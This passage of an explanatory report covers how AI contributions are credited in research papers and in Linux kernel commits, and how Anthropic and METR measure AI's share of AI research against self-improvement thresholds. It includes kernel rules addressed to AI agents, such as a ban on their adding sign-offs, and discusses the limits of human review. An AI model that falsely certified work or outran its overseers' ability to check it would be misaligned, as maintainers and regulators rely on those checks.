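| The researcher edited the draft | None | E3; the Form code is unclear |
| The researcher published the agent's records | None | T3 |

The AID statement would describe most of the agent's research but very little of the researcher's. Xexéo's codes would show that the AI supplied ideas and text while a person mostly approved them, but would leave out the analyses. It's also unclear whether the Form code should count a person's edits or only the AI's.

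The E3 could mislead readers, because the researcher reviewed all of the text but nobody has rerun three of the analyses it reports. GAIDeT's standard wording would be worse, because "full human oversight" would be false. DAISY's space for describing human review is more useful, if the researcher fills it in honestly. For this paper, the sentence "Nobody has rerun three of the five analyses" would help readers more than any of the codes.

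### Should AI have a CRediT role?

Many journals already collect CRediT roles, so they could conveniently record AI use there too, for example as a fifteenth role called "AI assistance". In a comment on Pinter and Suchikova's interview, Kim Eggleton of IOP Publishing asked whether GAIDeT could become an expansion of CRediT, which would make it much easier to introduce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also suggests that contributor taxonomies may need extending to cover research by AI.

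The best argument for this is that CRediT statements don't currently show whether a team used AI. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) analysed the credited roles in 117,211 PLOS ONE articles. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of a team credited with writing fell by 2.7 percentage points, and the share credited with ideation fell by 2.6. Scientists may have been asking chatbots for help they used to get from colleagues, but Bianchini and Coroama could not tell from the statements which teams had used AI.

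An "AI assistance" role would fit awkwardly in CRediT, which gives roles to people. If a person held the role, readers might think they had operated the AI, or that the AI had helped with that person's share of the work. If the model held it, the model would be listed among the people who did the research. The role would also be as vague as the statement Xexéo complains about, since it wouldn't show whether the AI had helped with the software, the writing or the hypothesis.

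Bianchini and Coroama avoid the second problem with CRediT-AIR, which keeps the 14 roles and adds a column rating AI involvement in each from 0 to 5. For their own paper, they gave 2 for conceptualization, 3 for the original draft and 0 for supervision. They say the system recognises AI's contribution without making the AI an author. The scale has a flaw, because an agent that completed a small part of the analysis alone could reasonably get either 1, which means occasional help, or 5, which means that the AI worked largely on its own.

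Other researchers would keep the two statements apart. Serhii Nazarovets, one of GAIDeT's creators, replied to Eggleton that journals could print a GAIDeT declaration directly after the CRediT roles. Some papers already have both kinds of statement, though the two are not always equally precise. In *Empowering patients to choose and providers to improve*, Walker, Sapin and colleagues list the standard roles of six authors. In a separate AI declaration, they report that ChatGPT shortened "certain paragraphs" but do not identify them.

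A parallel statement seems the better choice. Journals could introduce it without waiting for the committee that maintains CRediT, which says it lacks the money for a revision. Readers would also still know that everyone with a CRediT role is a person. But the statement should use CRediT's 14 headings, as CRediT-AIR does, so that readers can compare what people and AI did on each task.

### An identifier for the AI

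*AICID*, a 2026 white paper by Clément Vidal and Martin Monperrus, proposes identifying the AI system instead of describing its work. Many researchers have an ORCID, a number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. An AI system would get a similar number, the AI Contributor Identifier, with a public record of its name, model, version, creation date and published work. A person would have to log in with their own ORCID to obtain the identifier, and the record would display that ORCID so that anyone who found invented data in the AI's paper would know whom to ask.

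The identifier would prove only that someone with access to an ORCID account had registered the system. It would not show which parts of a paper the system produced, or whether its operator had used it on other papers without saying so. Operators would decide when an upgraded model needed a new identifier, so one identifier could cover two very different systems. The link to a person is only as reliable as the ORCID, and Vidal and Monperrus note that AI identities have already obtained identifiers in older systems.

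They also tell publishers that they could use the identifier to reject AI-authored papers at submission, which would give operators a strong reason not to register. The identifier would therefore work best at venues that accept AI authors. In the invented example, where only the researcher is an author, it would add little to the agent's name and version.

### A record of the work

Authors would depend less on memory if they kept their prompts and the AI's outputs. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers treat AI use as they treat a dataset or program, and package the evidence of it in an "AI Research Object". This would contain the model's version and settings, the prompts, the outputs and a record of the changes people made. A short inspection card would summarise the package for readers.

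They tried this by having a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, draft a literature review from human-written notes. They told the model to use only those notes and to mark any unsupported claim for a human to check. For anonymous peer review, they removed the transcripts but published hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone later alters the file, its hash will no longer match the published one.

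A hash can't show that a log is genuine, because an author could edit the log before computing the hash. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge the risk of later alteration. Depositing the hash with an independent archive during the project would help, as would having the AI company sign the log. Xexéo reserves T4 for records that outsiders can verify in ways like these.

Omissions are harder to detect, because even a signed log doesn't include conversations held in another account. Binkyte and colleagues propose including only exchanges that materially influenced the results, to keep the package manageable. A paper's author would have to judge which ones did, and could overlook a casual early chat that supplied the hypothesis.

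Suchikova objects to making authors submit their prompts because a project can involve hundreds of them, nobody can recreate the exact output without the same version and settings, and prompts may contain unpublished or confidential data. The difficulty of recreating output matters less here, because readers could use a log to find out who first suggested the hypothesis without regenerating anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that without such a record it may be impossible to tell a machine's discovery from a human one that an AI system reworded.

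Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Binkyte and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a summary and the hashes, and letting a trusted auditor see redacted logs.

DAISY takes an estimated five to ten minutes to fill in, while a full package takes much more work if the author used several chatbots over many months. An agent is easier to document because the software that runs it can save each step automatically, but someone then has to read thousands of steps. For most papers, the sensible arrangement is probably a short statement backed by records that the author keeps and an editor can ask to see.

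### Percentages

The organisers of Agents4Science had authors estimate AI's share of each stage in four percentage bands. Percentages look more precise than words such as "low" or "some", but mean little unless authors say what they are counting.

Suppose the researcher in the invented example replaced a fifth of the words in the agent's draft. The agent wrote 80% of the paper by word count. It ran five analyses and the researcher ran two, so it did 71% of the analyses. If it worked for three hours and the researcher for twelve, it did 20% of the work by time. All three figures are correct, so an author could report whichever one suited the journal.

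Intellectual contributions also do not divide neatly into shares. The paper could not have existed without both the researcher's question and the agent's hypothesis, so dividing the credit 60–40 would be a decision about what to value, even if it looked like a measurement.

A percentage can be useful when it has a stated unit and someone else can check it. For example, an author with saved drafts could calculate what percentage of the final wording came from a model. But a model that supplied only the central idea, in one sentence, would score close to zero by that measure.

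## How do software projects record and govern code written by AI?

Software projects already keep much of the record that journals are trying to introduce. Most store their code with Git, a program that saves every change as a commit with a date, a message and a named author. Anyone can look up, even years later, which commit introduced a line of code and its named author. AI-written code goes into the same record, and since late 2025 projects have disagreed about whether it needs to be labeled.

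### Roles in a commit

For every commit, Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the project's code. In a small project they are usually the same person. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, developers email proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who each look after one part of the kernel. A maintainer who accepts a patch becomes its committer, and the developer remains its author.

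Git takes the author and committer names on a commit from the settings on the computer, so an AI agent working on a developer's laptop commits code under the developer's name unless someone has set it up differently.

Linux kernel developers record other roles in lines called tags or trailers at the end of the commit message. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines these tags.

| Tag | What it records |
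|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | This person developed the patch or passed it on, and certifies the right to submit it |
| Co-developed-by | This person is a co-author; their own sign-off must come directly after |
| Reviewed-by | This person did a technical review and knows of no problem that should keep the patch out |
| Acked-by | This person approves, often as maintainer of the affected code |
| Tested-by | This person tested the patch successfully |
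| Reported-by | This person found the bug |
| Suggested-by | This person had the idea |

A reviewer's tag records an opinion, and the documentation states that it doesn't guarantee the patch will work. Every co-author must sign off, which excludes any participant that can't, although the rule wasn't designed with AI in mind.

### What a sign-off certifies

A sign-off consists of the words "Signed-off-by:", a name and an email address. By adding it, a developer agrees to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a short text that the kernel project adopted in 2004, a year after the software company SCO sued IBM over Unix code allegedly copied into Linux. The signer certifies one of three things:

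1. they created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence;
2. it is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence, which lets them submit it with changes;
3. another person who certified one of these gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

They also accept that the project may keep a public record of the contribution, including their name, indefinitely.

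The certificate does not cover whether the code works, so a developer could honestly sign off a patch full of bugs. It is closer to the copyright form that authors sign for a journal than to the ICMJE's accountability criterion.

A sign-off on a Linux kernel patch must come from a person because other people rely on it as a legal statement. If a company claims that some of its code has ended up in the kernel, the project can ask the signer where the patch came from, and a signer who lied risks their reputation. For this reason the kernel does not accept anonymous contributions. An AI agent has no rights to certify, and nobody could hold it responsible for a false statement. It could still easily produce the line, because one Git option adds a sign-off automatically using the name in the computer's settings, so the sign-off is useful only if a person decided to add it.

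Code from a language model doesn't fit the certificate well. The first option requires the signer to have created at least part of the contribution, and someone who typed a one-line prompt may not have, for much the same reason that the US Copyright Office doesn't count prompts alone as authorship. The second is risky because users rarely know which earlier work a model's output draws on. The third doesn't apply because an agent isn't a person who can certify anything. A project can refuse such code, or let a person certify it and accept the risk.

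### The Linux kernel's first AI rules

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, didn't want a rule specific to AI. In a November 2025 email to the kernel's mailing list, Torvalds (2025) pointed out that developers had long used programs such as Coccinelle to make the same change automatically in many places. He thought they should say whenever they had used a tool on a patch and explain how.

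Another kernel developer, Sasha Levin, was meanwhile writing instructions for AI agents. A draft from the same month told agents to add an "Assisted-by" line with their name and model version. When someone asked whether the version was necessary, Levin said that ideally it was, because it would show which models developers used and what results they got.

At their annual summit that December, the kernel's senior maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that developers should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin promised to put this in writing but did not commit to enforcing it.

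Levin first added the rules to the kernel's README, the introductory file for newcomers. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, feared that instructions for machines would gradually take over a file meant for people. Levin moved the rules to a separate document and left a notice in the README directing AI coding assistants to it. Corbet said he would apply the change if nobody objected strongly, and a few weeks later he reported no such objections.

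The rules entered the main version of the kernel on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log, and came out with Linux 7.0. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by tag, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter has four duties:

- to review all the AI-generated code;
- to make sure it complies with the kernel's licence;
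- to add their own sign-off;
- to take full responsibility for the contribution.

The duty to review goes well beyond the certificate, which covers only the right to submit code. Developers know what is in code they write by hand, but they might not know what is in an agent's code unless they read it. The researcher in the invented example could not honestly have signed off the agent's code on the basis of rerunning two of the five analyses.

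Developers also had to name the AI tool and model in an Assisted-by tag, along with any specialised analysis programs they used. The documentation's example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Basic tools such as editors and compilers did not have to be listed.

Some developers wanted stronger protection against "slop", a common word for careless AI output. Torvalds (2026) replied in January that people who send slop would never label it and that the documentation was "for good actors". A later patch to the contributors' guide nevertheless added a warning that omitting the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

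### Can a bot review a patch?

The kernel's rules covered AI-written contributions but not AI reviews, and this caused an argument in May 2026. Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches, had sent a Reviewed-by tag for a patch in which it found no problems. Krzysztof Kozlowski, a maintainer, objected that a bot cannot make the reviewer's statement. Another developer, Guenter Roeck, asked which rule this was based on.

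Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that a Reviewed-by tag implies agency, and that people who add themselves to a commit take on a "binding responsibility" for the change. There was also a practical objection, since kernel developers' software often copies reviewers into later emails about the code they reviewed, which is a waste if the address belongs to a bot. Roman Gushchin, who works on Sashiko, said the tag was meant only to tell maintainers that the review had finished and found no problems, and he agreed to stop sending it for now.

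Gushchin also noted that developers had credited software in Reported-by tags for years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, saw a subtle difference, because a report shows that a problem exists. He suggested that the bot send a plain sentence with a link. Carvalho de Melo preferred a new tag, "AI-analysed-by", for maintainers who wanted one (*Stop false review statements*, 2026).

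Kroah-Hartman's distinction is a good one. Anyone can check a bug report against the code, whether a person or an AI wrote the report. A clean review is much harder to check, so its value depends on how far the maintainer trusts the reviewer.

### From a model's name to no tag

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, another maintainer, proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM" (large language model), arguing that the existing tag gave software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Three weeks later Corbet (2026) circulated the patch more widely in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, because he didn't think it was his role to set the policy without a consensus. He also reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches, which seemed to undermine the rule.

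Theodore Tso, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public. Hildenbrand (2026) thought how much AI was used was much more relevant than whether it was used. He suggested adding notes to the tag, from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Hellwig (2026) thought the useful attributions were those that included the actual script the developer had run. Other developers can rerun a script and get the same change, which they usually can't do with a prompt.

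Ryabitsev had been teaching an agent to record how he used it. One of his commits had the line "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means writing the code. GAIDeT and AID ask scientists to complete similar task lists, but here the agent notes the tasks during the work, so nobody has to remember them months later. A list of tasks still can't show whether anyone checked the result.

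Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement altogether, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it advertised AI companies, and that nobody had clearly explained why the project wanted the information. Kroah-Hartman replied that he needed a "signal" that someone had used a model, so that he could review the patch accordingly. Another developer in the discussion suggested that authors could explain their AI use in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. That would give reviewers the information in more nuance without cluttering the permanent history. Nobody could enforce the rule either, because developers could deny having used AI.

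The Linux kernel project briefly adopted Brauner's wording, "Assisted-by: LLM", which appears in a September copy of its documentation. On 8 October, the maintainers decided at their summit in Prague to remove the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Levin, who had introduced the tag, sent the patch to remove it.

Levin's main evidence was that few people used the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had an Assisted-by tag. The count excludes merges, which only combine existing changes. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could infer nothing from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing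 the tag.

The kernel's 10% is higher than the 6% of JAMA Network submissions that disclosed AI use in October 2025. Developers believe actual use is much wider, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much. The 10% may also understate what developers disclosed, since at least one maintainer had been deleting the tags. The vocabulary method that researchers use on papers wouldn't help much, because it could detect an AI-written commit message but not AI-written code.

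Laurent Pinchart objected that the kernel project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that the project wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using tools, and sarcastically suggested banning compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. His argument against a ban is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Pinchart, because developers can use any tool and still disclose which one they used.

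By 5 November 2026 the Linux kernel documentation no longer contained the section on attribution or any mention of the tag. The ban on AI sign-offs and the submitter's four duties remained. Slashdot's headline overstates the change, because the project still asks contributors, in a separate document on generated content, to disclose code-generation tools. According to a report of the summit by the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was made and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter.

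LPAR complains that when serious defects turn up, nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI introduced them. LPAR also argues that unlabelled AI code will weaken the copyright on which the kernel's licence depends. Developers can still trace a defect to a commit and its author. They can no longer use tags to compare AI-assisted commits with the rest, but so many commits were untagged that the comparison would have been unreliable anyway. Tags with a model version could also have let maintainers list and recheck a particular model's commits if it turned out to make the same security mistake repeatedly.

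### Projects that ban AI code or allow it on conditions

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, contrasts the kernel with most open-source projects, which she says have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, treats code from language models as "tainted" and requires written approval for it from its core developers. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, began refusing AI-generated code in June 2025 because it doubted that contributors could certify where such code came from, as the certificate requires.

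Several other large projects allow AI code on conditions. Fedora, also a version of Linux, approved a policy in October 2025 that makes contributors responsible for what they submit. They must disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution comes unchanged from a tool. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of projects, has recommended a "Generated-by" line in the commit message since 2023. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted a rule in January 2026 that contributors must read and review AI output before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. This requirement is close to Mirończuk's authorial warrant, and reviewers can test it by asking contributors about the code.

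Quoting LWN in the July discussion, Pinchart noted that Kubernetes, which runs programs across large groups of computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but doesn't let them list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" or "co-developed" trailer. Pinchart wanted something similar for the kernel, with the information recorded outside the Git history.

A ban on AI-written code is no easier to enforce than a rule requiring contributors to tag it, since both depend on people admitting that they used AI. But when someone does admit it, a ban lets maintainers reject the patch without spending hours checking whether it works. That matters more to a small group of volunteers than to a project with many paid developers.

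### Tools that add themselves as co-authors

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, lets authors credit colleagues with a "Co-authored-by" line and displays their accounts beside the author's. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has by default added such a line naming Claude to the commits it makes, though users can turn this off. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, launched in 2025, was instead listed as the author, with the person who gave it the task as co-author.

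Brauner's complaint about free advertising applies even more strongly here, because the company that sells the tool chose the default. "Co-author" is also the wrong term under the kernel's rules, which require a co-author to sign off. The line is the same whether the tool fixed a typo or wrote the whole program.

The default has the advantage of not depending on anyone remembering or choosing to disclose, and most people who omit AI from their disclosures would probably leave a default unchanged. An automatic line with a neutral label, such as "Assisted-by", and Ryabitsev's list of tasks would keep that advantage without making the AI an author. A missing line still wouldn't prove that no AI was used, since anyone can delete a line from a commit message.

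### The invented example as a commit

Suppose the researcher in the invented example submits the agent's analysis code to a project that follows the kernel's rules, after reading all of it. Under the Linux 7.0 version, the commit message might be:

```
kidney: test whether early treatment slows disease

Add five analyses of the hospital data.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-2.1
Signed-off-by: A. Researcher <researcher@university.example>
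```

Under the November version, the tag would disappear and the explanation would go below a line of three dashes:

```
kidney: test whether early treatment slows disease

Add five analyses of the hospital data.

Signed-off-by: A. Researcher <researcher@university.example>
---
An AI agent proposed the hypothesis and wrote all of this code.
I have read the code and rerun analyses 1 and 2.
Nobody has rerun analyses 3, 4 and 5.
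```

The November version gives reviewers much more information. However, Git discards everything below the dashes when the maintainer applies the patch, so anyone who later reads the project's history will see only the researcher's name. The explanation remains in the mailing list's archive, if they think to look there. At Kubernetes, the explanation would go in the pull request, with much the same result.

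Putting the three sentences above the dashes would be better than either, because they would stay with the code permanently and contain no advertisement. Torvalds's November 2025 suggestion that developers describe how they used a tool is nearly the same.

### Can people still review it all?

The kernel's rules rely on a person being able to review all the code an AI writes. Torvalds's experience in October 2026 shows that this is hard even for an expert. He had Claude Code write a fix for an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to press reports collected by Slashdot, the AI wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. Other reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds handed the work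 to another developer who knew the problem well. The review process worked in this case, but it depended on reviewers having time to look closely.

AI is also using up that time. Rudra (2026) reports in *GKH Deleted a Driver from Linux Kernel Because AI Kept on Finding* that Kroah-Hartman deleted the vme_user driver from the kernel in November because people kept sending useless AI-generated bug reports about it and, he said, nobody used it. The kernel's AI rules now require an assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, and state plainly anything it could not build or test. They also forbid the assistant from sending the report itself, so a person has to look at it first.

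Maintainers have responded partly by using more AI. Posch reports that Jakub Kicinski, a kernel maintainer, announced in August that there was money to run Meta's language models on patches, with several leading models checking each patch to filter out invented problems. This saves reviewers from many false alarms. Reviewers are still needed because, under the kernel's customs, a model can report a fault but its review can't count as assurance that there are none.

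Suppose a firm's developers use AI to double the number of changes they make, and the share that the firm later reverts stays the same. The firm still reverts about twice as many changes. The share leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or that people repaired with further changes, so a steady share does not show that quality has held up. If every change still needs a human reviewer, each developer also has about twice as many to review.

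The hardest case is a rewrite too large for anyone to read. Suppose one engineer supervises an AI agent that translates a 500,000-line program into another programming language in two weeks. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, one person would need about 1,250 hours to read that much code, or roughly seven months of full-time work.

Nobody could meet the kernel's requirement to review all the AI-generated code in those two weeks. A port has a safeguard that new code lacks, because the old program shows what the new one should do and developers can run the same tests on both. These tests can cover behaviour that a tired reviewer would miss, but they can't find faults in situations nobody thought to test.

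One person can still answer for such a rewrite in the sense Smith meant when he compared a guarantor to a government minister, by choosing the tests, deciding when the evidence is good enough, publishing the change, and repairing or withdrawing it if it fails. But they can't answer for it from close personal knowledge of the work, as Rennie, Yank and Emanuel wanted. A project that accepts a rewrite on those terms should say so in the commit and name the tests it relied on instead of having someone read the code.

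## How do AI companies measure AI's share of their own research?

AI companies track how much of their engineering and research their own models do, and they publish some of these figures as percentages.

Regulators and safety researchers follow these figures because the companies use their models to build the next ones. If a better model speeds up the research that produces its successor, progress could accelerate and leave less time to test each system or write rules for it. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, that some observers see AI's growing role in this research as evidence that full automation is on the way.

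Some companies have committed to act if AI speeds up their research enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defined a critical level of AI self-improvement. A model could reach it by delivering a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

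Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a lower bar. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). For the bar to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

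Both thresholds are about speed. The share of work that AI does is only indirect evidence of how much faster the research is going.

### Code that Claude wrote

In the filing for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), the amended filing adds that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

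Earlier figures differ from this one. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", and that an OpenAI employee made a similar claim about OpenAI. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put it at 80%. The figures almost certainly differ because of how they were produced, not because Claude's share fell and then recovered. Cherny was posting an informal estimate on social media, and the later figures depend on which code the company counts. The Decoder gives Claude's share as over 80% of production code, the code that runs Anthropic's products and systems, and over 90% once scripts and experimental code are included.

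"Wrote" is also imprecise. An engineer who specifies every function and rejects five drafts may end up with the same percentage of AI-written code as one who types a single sentence and accepts the result. In 2024, when most AI coding help consisted of suggested completions, Google researchers gave an unusually exact definition, though it measures only typing. They divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand, excluding pasted text. By that measure, AI supplied half the characters.

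The 45-fold increase is even easier to misread. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, had already explained why the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter need not mean eight times the research value. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

Suppose engineers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish at most twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An increase of eight times, or 45, therefore means that at least one assumption is wrong. AI may also be speeding up the other work, or much of the extra code may be tests and experiments that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand. The first would speed up research a great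 deal and the second perhaps only a little, but counting code doesn't distinguish between them.

### Research that Claude led

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that companies report the share of their AI research and development that AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

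"Led" is a stricter standard than "wrote", because a model can write all the code for an experiment that a person designed. But the measured share depends heavily on how the company divides the work. Training a new model might count as one task or several hundred, and the few decisions that matter most could barely affect the total if they are counted alongside many routine jobs. Any percentage share of a paper has the same problem.

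Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which makes it practical to classify a very large amount of work. But a model could misjudge who had the decisive idea, especially if a project's record contains every step the agent took and little of what people said in meetings. Using the same model throughout would make the trend more reliable than the estimate for any single month, since a constant bias affects every month. If the rating model changes, part of an increase can come from the new model.

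Surveying staff has problems too. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 people and studied how staff used Claude Code. The company's February 2026 risk report cited a survey about model use, but METR (2026) judged that the survey's results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed. METR, which has run its own surveys, considers them cheap and useful but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

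Companies can test one ability directly with an experiment. Anthropic deliberately picked hard decision points from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is better evidence about research judgement than a count of AI-written code, but 64% is not Claude's success rate across all research decisions, because the test used only hard ones.

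### METR's assessment

METR had much better access than most outside evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, including training metrics, computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

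METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate drew partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

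| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz adds that the unreleased models matter, because someone who saw only the public ones could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

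METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, but they thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Globaia reports that METR found the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

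The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes the cause. The index's leading scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That speedup was at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic got the same gain from the same training method a year later, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

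This is a serious alternative for late 2025, and METR partly accepts it. It is harder to assess for October 2026 because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say when a redaction mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders know that METR saw more than the benchmark scores, but they can't judge whether they would have interpreted the rest the same way.

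### The August report and the threshold

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI's effect on the pace of the company's research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

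METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It made little sense for so much to depend on whether such an uncertain estimate was above or below two.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met it. On 10 November, in another amended filing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

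The policy allows this because it treats an expected speed-up the same as an observed one. There is a good case for acting on an expectation, since a change in a benchmark trend takes months to show up clearly, and a company that waited for certainty might have trained another model by then. But outsiders have almost no way to check a forecast that rests on unpublished data. By relying on a forecast, Anthropic also avoided saying whether METR and Cotra were right about the models it already had.

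A company that sells a coding tool has an incentive to report a high share of AI-written code, which is good publicity, but a low estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, because a high one brings scrutiny and perhaps new obligations. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access and letting it publish criticism, but the August report is a reason to prefer an outsider's estimate to the company's summary of its own.

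### What the figures can be used for

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes metrics that companies and governments could track, recommends using several because no single one measures automation perfectly. These include how researchers divide their time and how companies split their research budgets between capital, such as computers, and labour. If AI were replacing researchers' work, the capital share should rise, however "led" is defined. According to the proposal, companies may be able to share some metrics only with governments or auditors. Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its internal data so that they can monitor measures like its own.

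These figures are good enough to show a trend and to prompt a closer look. Even if Claude's ratings for August were twice its true share of research, the share would still have risen from under 1% to 13% in six months, and a regulator would have reason to ask questions. Forecasting from the figures requires more assumptions. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That assumes the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks were, but companies probably hand over the easiest first.

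A CRediT statement names who did each kind of work, whereas Anthropic's 26% describes a whole company's activity and does not identify the people who supervised it. Some named people are accountable for the 90% figure, because American law lets investors sue the company, its directors and the executives who sign such a filing if it contains a materially false statement. That makes them accountable for the figure's accuracy, but not for any particular piece of the code.

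The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who caused a particular error. Suppose Claude writes 90% of a company's code and people write the hardest 10%, where mistakes are three times as common. People would then have written a quarter of the faulty code, so an investigator who blamed Claude by default would be wrong in one case out of four. Looking up the commit would be a better way to find out who wrote the faulty code.

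The share doesn't determine individual credit either. If Claude led 26% of the research behind a new model, that doesn't mean each engineer on the team did 74% of their own job. One may have handed nearly everything to Claude, and another may have had the idea that made the model work. A hiring committee would have to ask the company what a particular person did.
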